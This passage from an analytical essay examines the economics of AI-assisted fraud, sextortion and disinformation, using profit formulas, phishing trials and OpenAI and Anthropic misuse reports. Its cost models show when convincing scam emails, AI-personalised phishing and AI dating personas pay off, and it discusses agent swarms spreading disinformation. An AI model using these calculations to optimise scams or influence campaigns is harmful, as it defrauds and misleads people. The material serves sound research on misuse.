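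Doubling the share of recipients who pay adds $20,000 to profit because the costs stay the same, while making the messages free adds only $1,000. In a campaign like this one, AI would raise profits far more by making the messages work better than by making them cheaper to send.

Real response rates can be much lower. In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed links in some of its spam to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. Over 26 days, the part of the botnet they watched sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, roughly one for every 12 million messages. Their purchases would have come to $2,731.88. The researchers estimated they were seeing about 1.5% of the network, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in about $7,000 a day, before the senders split it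 with the pharmacy's operators.

Storm's owners could get by on so little revenue only because sending messages cost them almost nothing. At the retail price of the time, a little under $80 per million, the 350 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, several times what they earned. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves instead of selling delivery. This complicates the second half of prediction 1, because a very profitable crime can support a chain of suppliers, but when margins are thin, the same people may have to do everything.

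The formula also leaves out the effort scammers spend on people who reply but never pay. According to Herley, this effort is why an absurd email can suit a scammer better than a believable one. In a catalogue of scam emails he examined, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, even though the mention of Nigeria is enough to warn off most readers.

Adding the cost of answering replies to the example above shows why this helps. Suppose a believable email draws 1,000 replies, 10 of those people eventually pay, and each conversation takes $20 of a worker's time. The conversations cost $20,000, which turns the profit of $13,500 into a loss of $6,500. Now suppose an absurd email draws only 100 replies but keeps 8 of the 10 payers. Income falls to $16,000, but the conversations cost only $2,000, so the fraudster makes $7,500.

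If a chatbot handles each conversation for $0.20, the believable email returns $13,300 and the absurd one $9,480. With these numbers, the believable email earns more whenever a conversation costs less than about $4.40. Herley's result depends on expensive human labour, so if AI makes conversations cheap, fraudsters have less reason to drive sceptics away and more reason to write a convincing message. Mazurczyk and colleagues assumed that more believable content serves the attacker better, which was often false for fraud but may be becoming true because of AI.

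Scammers can also find promising targets by going back to people who have already paid. Herley suggests that victims of a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a second one that promises to recover their money. OpenAI found an operation of this kind, also very likely based in Cambodia, which it called "False Witness". The scammers used ChatGPT to create material for at least six fake law firms, including false bar membership cards, and told fraud victims to pay a 15% "service fee" before receiving their recovered funds.

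### What AI has changed in fraud

The newest official American figures come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, and cyber-enabled fraud accounted for 85% of them. About 22,000 complaints contained AI-related information, with reported losses of $893 million.

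| Crime type | Losses in all complaints | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (impersonating executives or suppliers) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
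| Extortion | $122 million | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All crime types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true AI share is probably higher. The FBI notes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, and a well-written message can't be identified as AI-generated just by reading it. But a fraud reported as involving AI might have succeeded without it. The annual totals don't isolate AI's effect either. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and have grown more slowly in percentage terms since then.

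Controlled trials can isolate the effect of AI better, though they measure clicks rather than money. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested personalized phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities. Their software searched the web for each person, built a profile and wrote the email. Ordinary phishing emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, while emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each drew clicks from 54%. Having a person check and adjust the AI's work raised the figure only to 56%.

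Each group had only about 25 people, so the equality is less certain than it looks. The participants had also told the researchers their affiliation and field of work and were expecting targeted marketing emails, which made them easier to profile and perhaps more likely to click than strangers.

A much larger trial found that people wrote more effective personalised phishing emails than AI did. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran inside a university's security training with about 7,700 recipients. Starting from only an email address, the AI system collected public information and wrote a personal message. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, whether people or AI had written them. The rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for those personalised by people.

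AI's advantage in that trial was its price, about $0.03 for each personalised email. These emails got 6.1 more clicks per hundred recipients than generic ones, so they pay for themselves if a click is worth more than about 50 cents to the fraudster. If personalising an email by hand takes $1 of someone's time, the extra clicks it brings over the AI version justify the expense only when each is worth about $7 or more. On these assumptions, fraudsters would still do best to use human writers for the most valuable targets, but AI makes it worthwhile to personalise emails to less valuable ones too.

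Czybik and colleagues used only freely available models on their own machines, and Heiding and colleagues used models from 2024. Fraudsters can now use much stronger ones, so both trials probably understate what automated phishing can do today. *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026) suggests that the depth of personalisation also matters. In 1,436 evaluations of AI-written messages, those at the most personalised of four levels scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness, on a 100-point scale, than those at the least personalised. However, participants said what they would do, and people who know they are judging phishing emails may behave differently from people clearing their inbox.

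Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. They also cite an earlier simulation in which phishing paid so little that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up. If the simulation was right, the increase may matter more for attracting people who previously had better options than for enriching existing phishers.

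Phishing needs one click, while a romance scam needs weeks of conversation, so cheap labour should make the most difference in romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared AI and human partners in conversations meant to build trust. Participants trusted the AI partner more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human partners. This suggests that a scam centre could automate the trust-building stage without losing victims, although the request was an experimental task and the result does not show that participants would have handed over their savings. The FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficking victims to work for them. Those scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025.

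One company has already automated such conversations on a large scale. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or more than 90 for each person. Users had a quota of messages and matches and paid for more with in-app coins. The studio could therefore earn money for as long as a conversation continued and did not need a final "kill".

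The studio still needed people to make the app seem authentic. Roughly one profile in four belonged to a real gig worker, who appeared on live video calls and followed users back on social media. A weaker AI model suggested three replies for the worker to choose from. The studio paid these workers for each message, call or follow.

Specialists also supplied one another in this case. The studio bought access to AI models through resellers who helped it evade Anthropic's regional restrictions, and it used models from several companies for different jobs. In a related case from 2025, someone offered other scammers a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages. "Date Bait" looks different because it divided the work among departments of one organisation. Fraud can be organised either way, and AI could encourage either arrangement, since it lets one person do more of the work but also gives other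 people something to sell.

### Extortion and the faked intimate image

An extortionist has to make the victim believe two things: that refusing will bring harm, and that paying will prevent it. A simple inequality captures both. Let H be the amount the victim would give to avoid the harm for certain, a the chance of harm if the victim refuses, and b the chance of harm even after payment. The victim has reason to pay a demand D only if

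D < (a − b)·H.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone would pay $10,000 to guarantee that a photograph stays private, and thinks publication is 60% likely if they refuse the extortionist and 20% likely if they pay. They have reason to pay up to $4,000. If they come to think publication is 50% likely even after paying, the limit falls to $1,000. An extortionist therefore earns less if they look certain to come back for more.

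Criminals extort money with stolen data by proving that they hold it. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts followed by demands to "pay or leak". They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They needed real secret data to do this, and had to break in to get it.

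Sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images, also used to require a real secret. Typically the offender poses as a romantic prospect and persuades the victim to send pictures. An offender who can fake a convincing intimate image from an ordinary photograph does not have to win the victim's trust or break into anything. Anybody with a picture online becomes a possible victim, not just people who have shared an intimate image, and each threat takes less work to prepare.

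The faked image also changes who is deceived, because the victim knows it is false. The threat works because relatives, classmates or employers might believe the image, or because it would be humiliating even if they did not. In effect, the offender threatens to publish disinformation about one person unless that person pays. This is the closest that ordinary cybercrime comes to disinformation, and it earns money only while the content stays unpublished.

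It is less clear that faked images make each threat more profitable. A victim who has never sent anyone a picture may feel more able to deny the image, which lowers H. As fakes become familiar, even victims of real images may be able to claim they are fake. Paying also protects the victim less, because the offender has no unique image to give up and could make another the next day, so b rises. A calm person might refuse to pay for these reasons, but offenders rely on panic. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often stop sextortion victims from asking for help.

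The FBI's centre received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, which it breaks down by the victim's age but not by whether an image was real. About 2% of all extortion complaints (1,764 of 89,129) were AI-related, with losses of $2.9 million. These figures are weak evidence of how common extortion with faked images is, because they include other uses of AI and leave out victims who didn't report. They give no sign so far that faked images have become a major source of criminal income.

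Losses are also a poor measure of this crime. People under 20 made 11,316 of the sextortion reports and lost $1.3 million, an average of about $115 each. People over 60 made 6,121 and lost $14.9 million, about $2,400 each. Teenagers have little money, and some offenders demand more images instead of cash. For those offenders, v is not a sum of money, even though sextortion is a recognised cybercrime. The FBI referred more than 5,700 reports involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

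Some extortionists use fakes to deceive the victim directly. In a "virtual kidnapping", criminals demand a ransom for someone they have not kidnapped, and the FBI has warned that they now send altered "proof-of-life" pictures. A phone call from the supposed hostage would end the scheme, but the family only has to believe in the kidnapping until they pay.

### When the reader is not the one who pays

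False content aimed at the public can earn money without taking any from the people who believe it. Mazurczyk and colleagues gave two examples that work quite differently: the Macedonian websites of 2016 and fake news planted to move share prices.

The Macedonian sites earned money from advertising. Their owners, many of them young people in the town of Veles, published sensational and often invented stories about the American election, promoted them on Facebook and collected a small payment when visitors saw or clicked on the advertisements. The owners earned the same whether a visitor believed the story, laughed at it or came to argue, so p in the formula is the share of people who click, not the share who are persuaded. Such a business needs headlines that make people want to open the story, and any false belief is a by-product.

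AI changes this business mainly by lowering the cost of an article. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a site earns $2 for every 1,000 page views. An article that costs $20 to write needs 10,000 views to cover its cost, while one that costs two cents needs only 10. An AI content farm is a website that publishes machine-written articles in bulk to collect advertising income. Its owner can profit from articles that hardly anyone reads, as long as there are enough of them and advertisers keep paying. Not all of these articles are false, and a false one isn't necessarily disinformation if the owner never checked it and doesn't care whether it's true.

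The same production method can serve a political network that sells no advertising. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. The accounts wrote and translated material for Rybar's own channels, and also appeared to act as a content farm for X and Telegram accounts with no open connection to Rybar. Readers can't tell from the posts alone whether an advertiser or a political sponsor is behind them. The difference matters for stopping a content farm, because an advertising network can cut off one funded by ads by refusing to pay it.

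People who manipulate share prices make their money from other investors. They buy rarely traded shares in a small company, spread false good news about it, and sell when readers' purchases have pushed up the price. Someone who buys a million shares at 10 cents each and sells them at an average of 12 cents gains $20,000 from people who bought late and will probably never know who sold to them. Email spammers were doing this long before generative AI.

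Stock manipulation is the form of public disinformation that most resembles fraud. The deception only has to last until the manipulator sells the shares, so even a prompt correction may come too late. Like other fraudsters, the manipulator also gets clear feedback, because anyone can compare the timing of the messages with the price and volume of trading.

AI helps market manipulators impersonate trusted people more convincingly. The FBI describes fake "investment clubs", promoted on social media, that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Clubs aimed at investors in US stocks led to about 1,600 complaints in 2025, with losses of about $160 million, or roughly $100,000 per complaint. Those losses, which may include plain theft as well as price manipulation, were more than 50 times the losses in all AI-related extortion complaints.

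In influence campaigns for hire, a client pays a contractor to spread the client's message. The "Bogus Bylines" operation probably worked this way. The contractor pays for staff, accounts and software out of the fee and keeps the rest as profit. AI raises that profit if it lowers these costs and the client keeps paying the same fee.

The contractor earns the fee by satisfying the client, whether or not the content persuades the public. Clients can count posts, accounts and views, but they can rarely tell how many minds changed. A contractor therefore has good reason to produce whatever looks impressive in a report, and AI is well suited to producing it in bulk. A large volume of cheap content from such a firm may be better evidence that clients want impressive reports than that the content affects voters.

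### When the aim is political

Prediction 1 holds for fraud, most extortion, and disinformation that earns somebody advertising money, a trading profit or a fee. It fails as a general account of why people spread disinformation, because sponsors of political disinformation usually do not expect to earn back what they spend. The part about specialists is somewhat more accurate than the part about motive. For example, the Russian Doppelgänger operation did not need to earn money, but it paid commercial suppliers for domain names, hosting and advertisements.

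Governments can also run deception campaigns without a market. OpenAI banned an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described a campaign against critics at home and abroad with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The campaign's managers, like those of "Date Bait", wanted regular reports. The scammers could put a sum in rupiah beside each name, but there is no comparable unit for a dissident who has stopped posting or a foreign reader who now distrusts a prime minister.

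In fraud, v is a sum of money that somebody can look up in a bank account, but in politics it is whatever the sponsor thinks a changed mind is worth. Suppose the million-message campaign aims to change votes instead. It costs $6,500, counting the expected punishment, and persuades 10 people, so it is worthwhile if the sponsor values each vote at more than $650. One government might value a vote at $5 and another at $5,000, and there is no market price to check either figure against. We can still use the formula to describe the sponsor's choice, but not to predict which campaigns will stop.

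A political sponsor's budget limits its spending. With a budget B, a set-up cost F and a cost c per person reached, the sponsor can reach at most N = (B − F)/c people. If $100,000 is left after set-up and each person costs one cent to reach, that is 10 million people. If AI halves the cost per person, the sponsor can reach 20 million. If platforms instead double it to two cents, the sponsor can reach only 5 million, but the campaign continues for as long as someone approves the budget.

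## Whether AI widens the reach of disinformation

Prediction 2 is that disinformation reaches more people as it becomes cheaper. In the formula for expected return, c is the cost of reaching one more person. It covers both making the content and distributing it, and AI has mainly cut the cost of making it.

How much AI widens an operation's reach depends on how much of the budget goes to writing and how much to distribution. Suppose an operation pays 44 cents to have a post written and $2 for the accounts and advertising that show it to 1,000 people. If AI made the writing free, the same budget would reach 22% more people. If the cost of distribution fell by half instead, it would reach 69% more.

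### The cost of making content

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much a language model could save a propagandist who needs large numbers of short social media posts. Musser compared two ways of working. In one, people write every post. In the other, AI drafts the posts and people check them before they go out. The comparison needs five quantities (Musser writes L, α, p and IC for the last four):

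- w is a worker's hourly wage;
- h is the number of posts a worker can write in an hour;
- s is how many times faster a worker can check a draft than write a post;
- u is the share of drafts good enough to use;
- m is the cost of generating one draft.

A post written by hand costs w/h. A worker who checks drafts gets through s·h of them in an hour, so each draft costs w/(s·h) + m, and only a share u of them can go out. AI is therefore cheaper when

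(w/(s·h) + m)/u < w/h.

Since m is tiny compared with wages, this is roughly s·u > 1. Suppose a worker earns $5 an hour and writes 10 posts in that time, so each post costs 50 cents. If she can check drafts five times as fast as she writes posts, and each draft costs one cent to generate, a checked draft costs 11 cents. A usable post then costs about 15 cents if three quarters of the drafts are good enough and 44 cents if a quarter are. If only a fifth are, it costs 55 cents, more than a post she writes herself.

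Musser took wages and workloads from press reports on Russian operations, whose staff earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Labor therefore cost an average of 44 cents a post. Nobody had measured s for this kind of work, so Musser let it vary between 2 and 10 and tried 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain values. On average, AI saved money once about 25% of its drafts were usable. With 75% usable, it cut the cost of content by about two thirds, saving more than $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts.

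Those estimates date from the first months of GPT-4. Musser thought most campaigns would still need a person to check each draft, but some operators now let the software run almost unattended, which removes most of the wage bill as well. Musser also found that AI companies can do little to raise costs again by monitoring for propagandists and closing their accounts. If a freely available model is 90% as good, the best possible monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of the same 10-million-post campaign, because the operator can switch to the free model.

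The model covers only the cost of content. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts, so the two-thirds saving may apply to the smaller part of the total cost.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied what happened when a real operation adopted AI. DC Weekly was a fake American news site with invented journalists, run by an operation with ties to Russia. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites, mainly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is known because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes with the articles, including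 one that day naming the model.

Wack and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with the whole earlier period would have exaggerated the increase. A measure of topic diversity also rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and the site gave more attention to guns and crime, even after allowing for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

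To see whether quality had fallen, they showed articles about the war in Ukraine, 10 from each period, to 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

This is good evidence that AI helped a working propaganda outlet publish more without losing quality, although Wack and colleagues can't rule out simultaneous changes inside the operation. It is weaker evidence for the kind of saving Musser calculated. DC Weekly had been copying articles word for word, which was already cheap, so it had few writers to replace. AI probably helped in other ways. It scored articles for importance, which may have helped the operators choose what to steal faster, and it could slant neutral articles the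 way they wanted, so they no longer had to steal only from partisan sites.

Wack and colleagues counted DC Weekly's articles but not its readers. The site was useful to its operators because of more than a dozen carefully invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, shared with their followers one that falsely accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts. The AI-rewritten news probably made the site look real to people who followed a link to one of these stories.

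Propagandists could produce this much content before generative AI. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its work on the 2016 US election. By comparison, DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over eight months. The agency's content reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook through 470 pages, accounts and groups. AI can replace many of the 400 people, but a new operation would still have to build or buy a similar set of pages, accounts and groups.

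### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely see how many people an operation reached, so many of them rate how far its content travelled. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed a way of doing this with evidence that outsiders can observe and check. *The Breakout Scale* has six categories:

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
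| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Amplification by a celebrity, politician or other prominent person |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

If fake accounts post an invented story about a mayor in a Facebook group for local football fans, the story is in Category 1. It moves to Category 2 if members of a Facebook gardening group start sharing it, and to Category 3 if it also spreads among parents on Telegram. It reaches Category 4 when the local newspaper reports it as fact, Category 5 when a famous singer repeats it, and Category 6 if the council cancels a contract because of it.

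The scale records what kinds of places a story reaches, which is only loosely related to how many people see it. An article on an obscure news site can put an operation in Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, while a post with 100,000 views may stay in Category 3. The scale also does not measure whether anyone believed the story.

### Two false fronts

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two operations that used ChatGPT and hid behind seemingly independent organisations or journalists. OpenAI rated one of them Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted.

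That operation, "Dark Clark", was a Russian campaign in Latin America, intended mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators appear to have controlled a think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local researchers who produced much of its published material and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

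The high rating came from a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a wartime Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet then reported that a school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the news, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

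AI appears to have had little to do with this chain of events. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign content, though they did generate some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The hoax that earned the rating needed only a plausible email from a false address, and journalists and a politician then spread it without being paid. The operation with the widest reach in OpenAI's records is therefore weak evidence that AI widens reach.

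Even the rating calls for some caution. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", since they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Press coverage confirms that a school held an event and a politician reacted to it. The claim that the email caused the event comes partly from the operators, who were writing for people who expected results.

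The other operation, "Bogus Bylines", gives better evidence that AI can help with distribution. Its Iran-based operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though only a fraction would have seen any particular article. Another was the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without review. OpenAI rated the article campaign Category 4.

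Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and is one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that AI produced language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, something an Iranian operation would have struggled with a few years ago. If he is right, better writing made disinformation easier to distribute as well as to produce, because the editor of a small outlet judges a stranger mainly by their prose. But this route is limited because an editor has room for only so many articles. The operation placed about six a month.

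The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These drew few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI rated them Category 2. The same people used the same AI tool for the comments and the articles, so the large difference in reach must have come from where they placed the material.

OpenAI sees this pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition on the Breakout Scale, because an article in a mainstream outlet puts an operation in Category 4. The finding is more informative about the fake accounts, which could have reached Category 3 or drawn in a celebrity but mostly did neither.

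### Seven posts from one prompt

A clearer test came from "Fish Food", an operation in which people linked to the Russian Rybar network used ChatGPT as a content farm. OpenAI found that the main user once generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six later appeared on X, each from a different account, and their views ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

The same model wrote all six tweets from the same prompt at the same time, so differences in how the writers worked can't explain why one tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views as another. The account with the most views had more than 600,000 followers, and the account with the fewest views had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text. Follower counts may not explain the whole gap, since the larger account also got about 3.6 times as many views per follower. The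 wording of the tweets differed too, and six tweets are a very small sample, but no plausible difference in wording would account for a gap that large.

Rybar's price list also suggests that distribution is the expensive part. The user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services offered to unnamed clients, including running accounts on X and Telegram, paid publication in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Plans for interference campaigns in Africa added local agents and large public events, and the most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that these plans went ahead. At Musser's average of 44 cents a post, $600,000 would pay for more than a million handwritten posts, so a client paying that much would mostly be buying something other than text.

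OpenAI sells the model, so it has an interest in finding that AI was not the decisive factor. But the view and follower counts came from X, and outsiders can compare them.

### What other operations achieved

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its Claude models describes operations that produced content in bulk with very few staff. The table compares two of them with three that OpenAI exposed, including the one described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The rating for that operation comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

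| Operation | What it produced | What investigators saw of its reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", about a court case in Argentina (OpenAI) | Articles, and fake accounts with orders to post 20 times a day | Typically fewer than 10 reactions per Facebook post; some articles in regional news outlets | 4 (low end) |
| "No Bell", Russian, aimed at Africa (OpenAI) | Facebook Pages, and articles by an invented academic | About 3,000 followers for one Page; articles on African news sites | 4 (low end) |
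| International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community promoted from Russia (Council on Foreign Relations) | Posts promoting the institute and its index of countries' sovereignty | Few views for most posts | 3 (low end) |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | No sign of spread to real communities | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Videos on several channels; no sign of a wider audience | 3 |

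One person ran the Bangladeshi operation, using a program to request headlines, stories and image descriptions from Claude in fixed batches. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them on YouTube up to a month ahead. In Musser's terms, this is close to full automation, with hardly any wages to pay. Yet Anthropic found no evidence that the content reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried it.

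The ratings in the table are not fully consistent. Anthropic reported that the Malaysian and Bangladeshi operations both used several platforms and found no breakout for either, but it put them in different categories. By the scale's definitions, the Bangladeshi operation also looks like a Category 2. A one-category difference between operations therefore means little, especially when different companies rated them.

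A Turkish technology company sold the platform aimed at Malaysia as a service, which shows how reach can be faked as well as content. Its customers could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's. Its dashboards recorded views and likes in the millions that Anthropic could not verify. Fake accounts viewing a post add nothing to N, which counts people, though they may impress the client who pays for them. (They may also persuade a platform's software to show the post to real users, which is presumably part of the attraction.)

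The most effective cases Anthropic reported involved people who already had an audience. Four users, working separately, used Claude to write and edit for Russian state media, including several branches of Sputnik and the English-language newsroom of RT. These outlets already had channels and viewers, so the users didn't have to build fake accounts. Claude-written text reached at least one live broadcast, though a Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views. Anthropic judged that AI raised a single employee's output well beyond what that person could have produced unaided.

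This evidence suggests that cheaper content most helps those who already have an audience. If a state broadcaster or an account with 600,000 followers triples its output, people will read many of the extra items, but a newcomer with 827 followers can do the same and remain obscure. AI may therefore do more to widen the reach of established propagandists than to help new ones get started, whereas the tools of online fraud have helped newcomers too.

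The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI and Anthropic can investigate only people who use their models. OpenAI discovered the Chinese "cyber special operations" through one user's status reports. The operators also used Chinese models on their own machines, and OpenAI could see that activity only where it surfaced in public. More careful operators probably run models on their own machines too, so the published cases may make AI-assisted operations look less effective than they are.

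### Why fraudsters need no audience

A fraudster can message victims directly. If one person in a hundred thousand pays, the other 99,999 don't need to share the message, recognise the sender or agree with one another. But most public disinformation, such as a rumour about a candidate, matters only if many people hear it, and they are more likely to hear it and take it seriously when it comes from someone they already follow.

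Fraudsters can also afford to pay more for each contact. In the invented examples earlier, each message in the mass scam brought in two cents on average, while the content farm earned a fifth of a cent per page view. The scammer could therefore spend ten times as much on delivery before losing money, though a political sponsor may value a reader more than the content farm does.

Fraudsters have some distribution problems too. Spam filters block their emails, and the "Date Bait" scammers had to buy advertisements. OpenAI judges that the distribution method significantly affects how well a scam works, however much AI the scammers use.

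Disinformation can also be sent directly to chosen people. The Peruvian hoax began with emails to schools from a false authority, much as a business email scam begins with a message from a false supplier. The staff of the Chinese operation forged documents and impersonated American officials to intimidate critics. OpenAI contrasts the operation's low-impact social media posts with its "allegedly high-impact outreach to the targets themselves". Prediction 2 should hold better for operations like these, because a sender who needs to reach only a few dozen people doesn't need followers. But a letter or telephone call would often work as well, so AI mainly helps by making each message quicker to write and easier to tailor.

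### Whether agents will solve distribution

In 2024 Ben Nimmo, who had created the Breakout Scale and was by then investigating influence operations for OpenAI, said that distribution was the main obstacle AI did not remove. Propagandists can generate content, he said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), but they will struggle unless they can put it in front of people "in a way that seems credible". A 2026 paper in *Science* on "malicious AI swarms" argues that AI agents will remove this obstacle too. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, and a swarm is many agents working together.

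The argument is plausible because much of the cost of distribution is labour. A fake account gains real followers when someone keeps it active, answers replies, learns a community's jokes and grievances, and remembers what it posted last month. Paid workers rarely do this well for dozens of accounts at once. AI agents could do it for thousands, test different approaches, and share what worked. They could also agree with one another in public to make a fringe opinion look common. If so, distribution would become cheaper, as writing did, because AI would do work that people had been paid to do.

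The strongest objection is that people have only so much time to read posts, however cheap accounts become, and a thousand new accounts compete for that time with one another as well as with everyone else. Operators also face obstacles other than labour, since platforms can require phone numbers or proof of identity and limit how widely new accounts' posts appear. The Malaysian platform had about a thousand accounts under central software control, a targeting system that covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and millions of voter records, yet Anthropic found no spread to real communities. This is only limited evidence against the argument, because the platform's accounts existed largely to inflate engagement figures, which made it cruder than the swarms that worry researchers.

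Agents may also avoid the competition for public attention by talking to people one at a time, as fraudsters do. The Chinese-run dating apps that Anthropic investigated show that such conversations are feasible. If a message costs a tenth of a cent, the 90 or so that each user of those apps received would cost about nine cents, and $100,000 would pay for roughly 1.1 million conversations of that length. But the apps' users had signed up looking for conversation. A stranger who opens by criticizing the Ukrainian government would get fewer replies, so the real cost per person would be higher.

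Private conversations would also be hard to detect with present methods. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but works less well for those that do not depend on wide exposure. A swarm that spent a year talking privately to 25,000 voters in a marginal district, and never produced a popular post, would probably rate only 1 or 2.

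## How far false content changes minds

Prediction 3 is that disinformation is more likely to persuade each person it reaches when it spreads online, and more likely still with AI. This would raise p, the share of people who comply, in the formula for expected return. Fraudsters can profit from a tiny p, but most political campaigns need a much larger one, so the same gain in persuasiveness may help fraudsters a lot and campaigns very little.

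### How much persuasion is enough

The hypothetical scam described earlier was profitable even if only one person in 100,000 paid. The fraudster gains the same amount from each victim, no matter how many others pay.

Votes work differently, because ten extra votes are worth nothing to a sponsor unless the result is very close. Let M be the winning margin in votes and W what the sponsor would gain from a different winner. Each voter who changes sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which narrows the gap by two. Before costs, a campaign that reaches N voters therefore returns

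W if 2·N·p > M, and nothing otherwise.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses Donald Trump's 0.77-percentage-point win in Wisconsin in 2016 as a yardstick for that year's Russian campaign. In a state with a million voters, the same margin would be 7,700 votes. A campaign that reached all of them would have to switch more than 3,850 votes to the losing candidate, or about one in 260. At the scam's success rate, it would switch ten and reduce the margin to 7,680. That rate made the fraudster a profit, but it would have to be almost 400 times higher to change the election result.

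Not every political aim has a threshold like this. An extremist group gains from each new recruit, much as a fraudster gains from each victim, and some sponsors need to influence only a few powerful people. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a network of AI personas that build psychological profiles of their targets and adapt their messages in real time. One dossier showed that the system had targeted 117 members of the US Congress. Changing a few legislators' votes could matter more than changing the votes of thousands of ordinary people. But the dossier is evidence only that GoLaxy wanted to influence these members, not that it succeeded.

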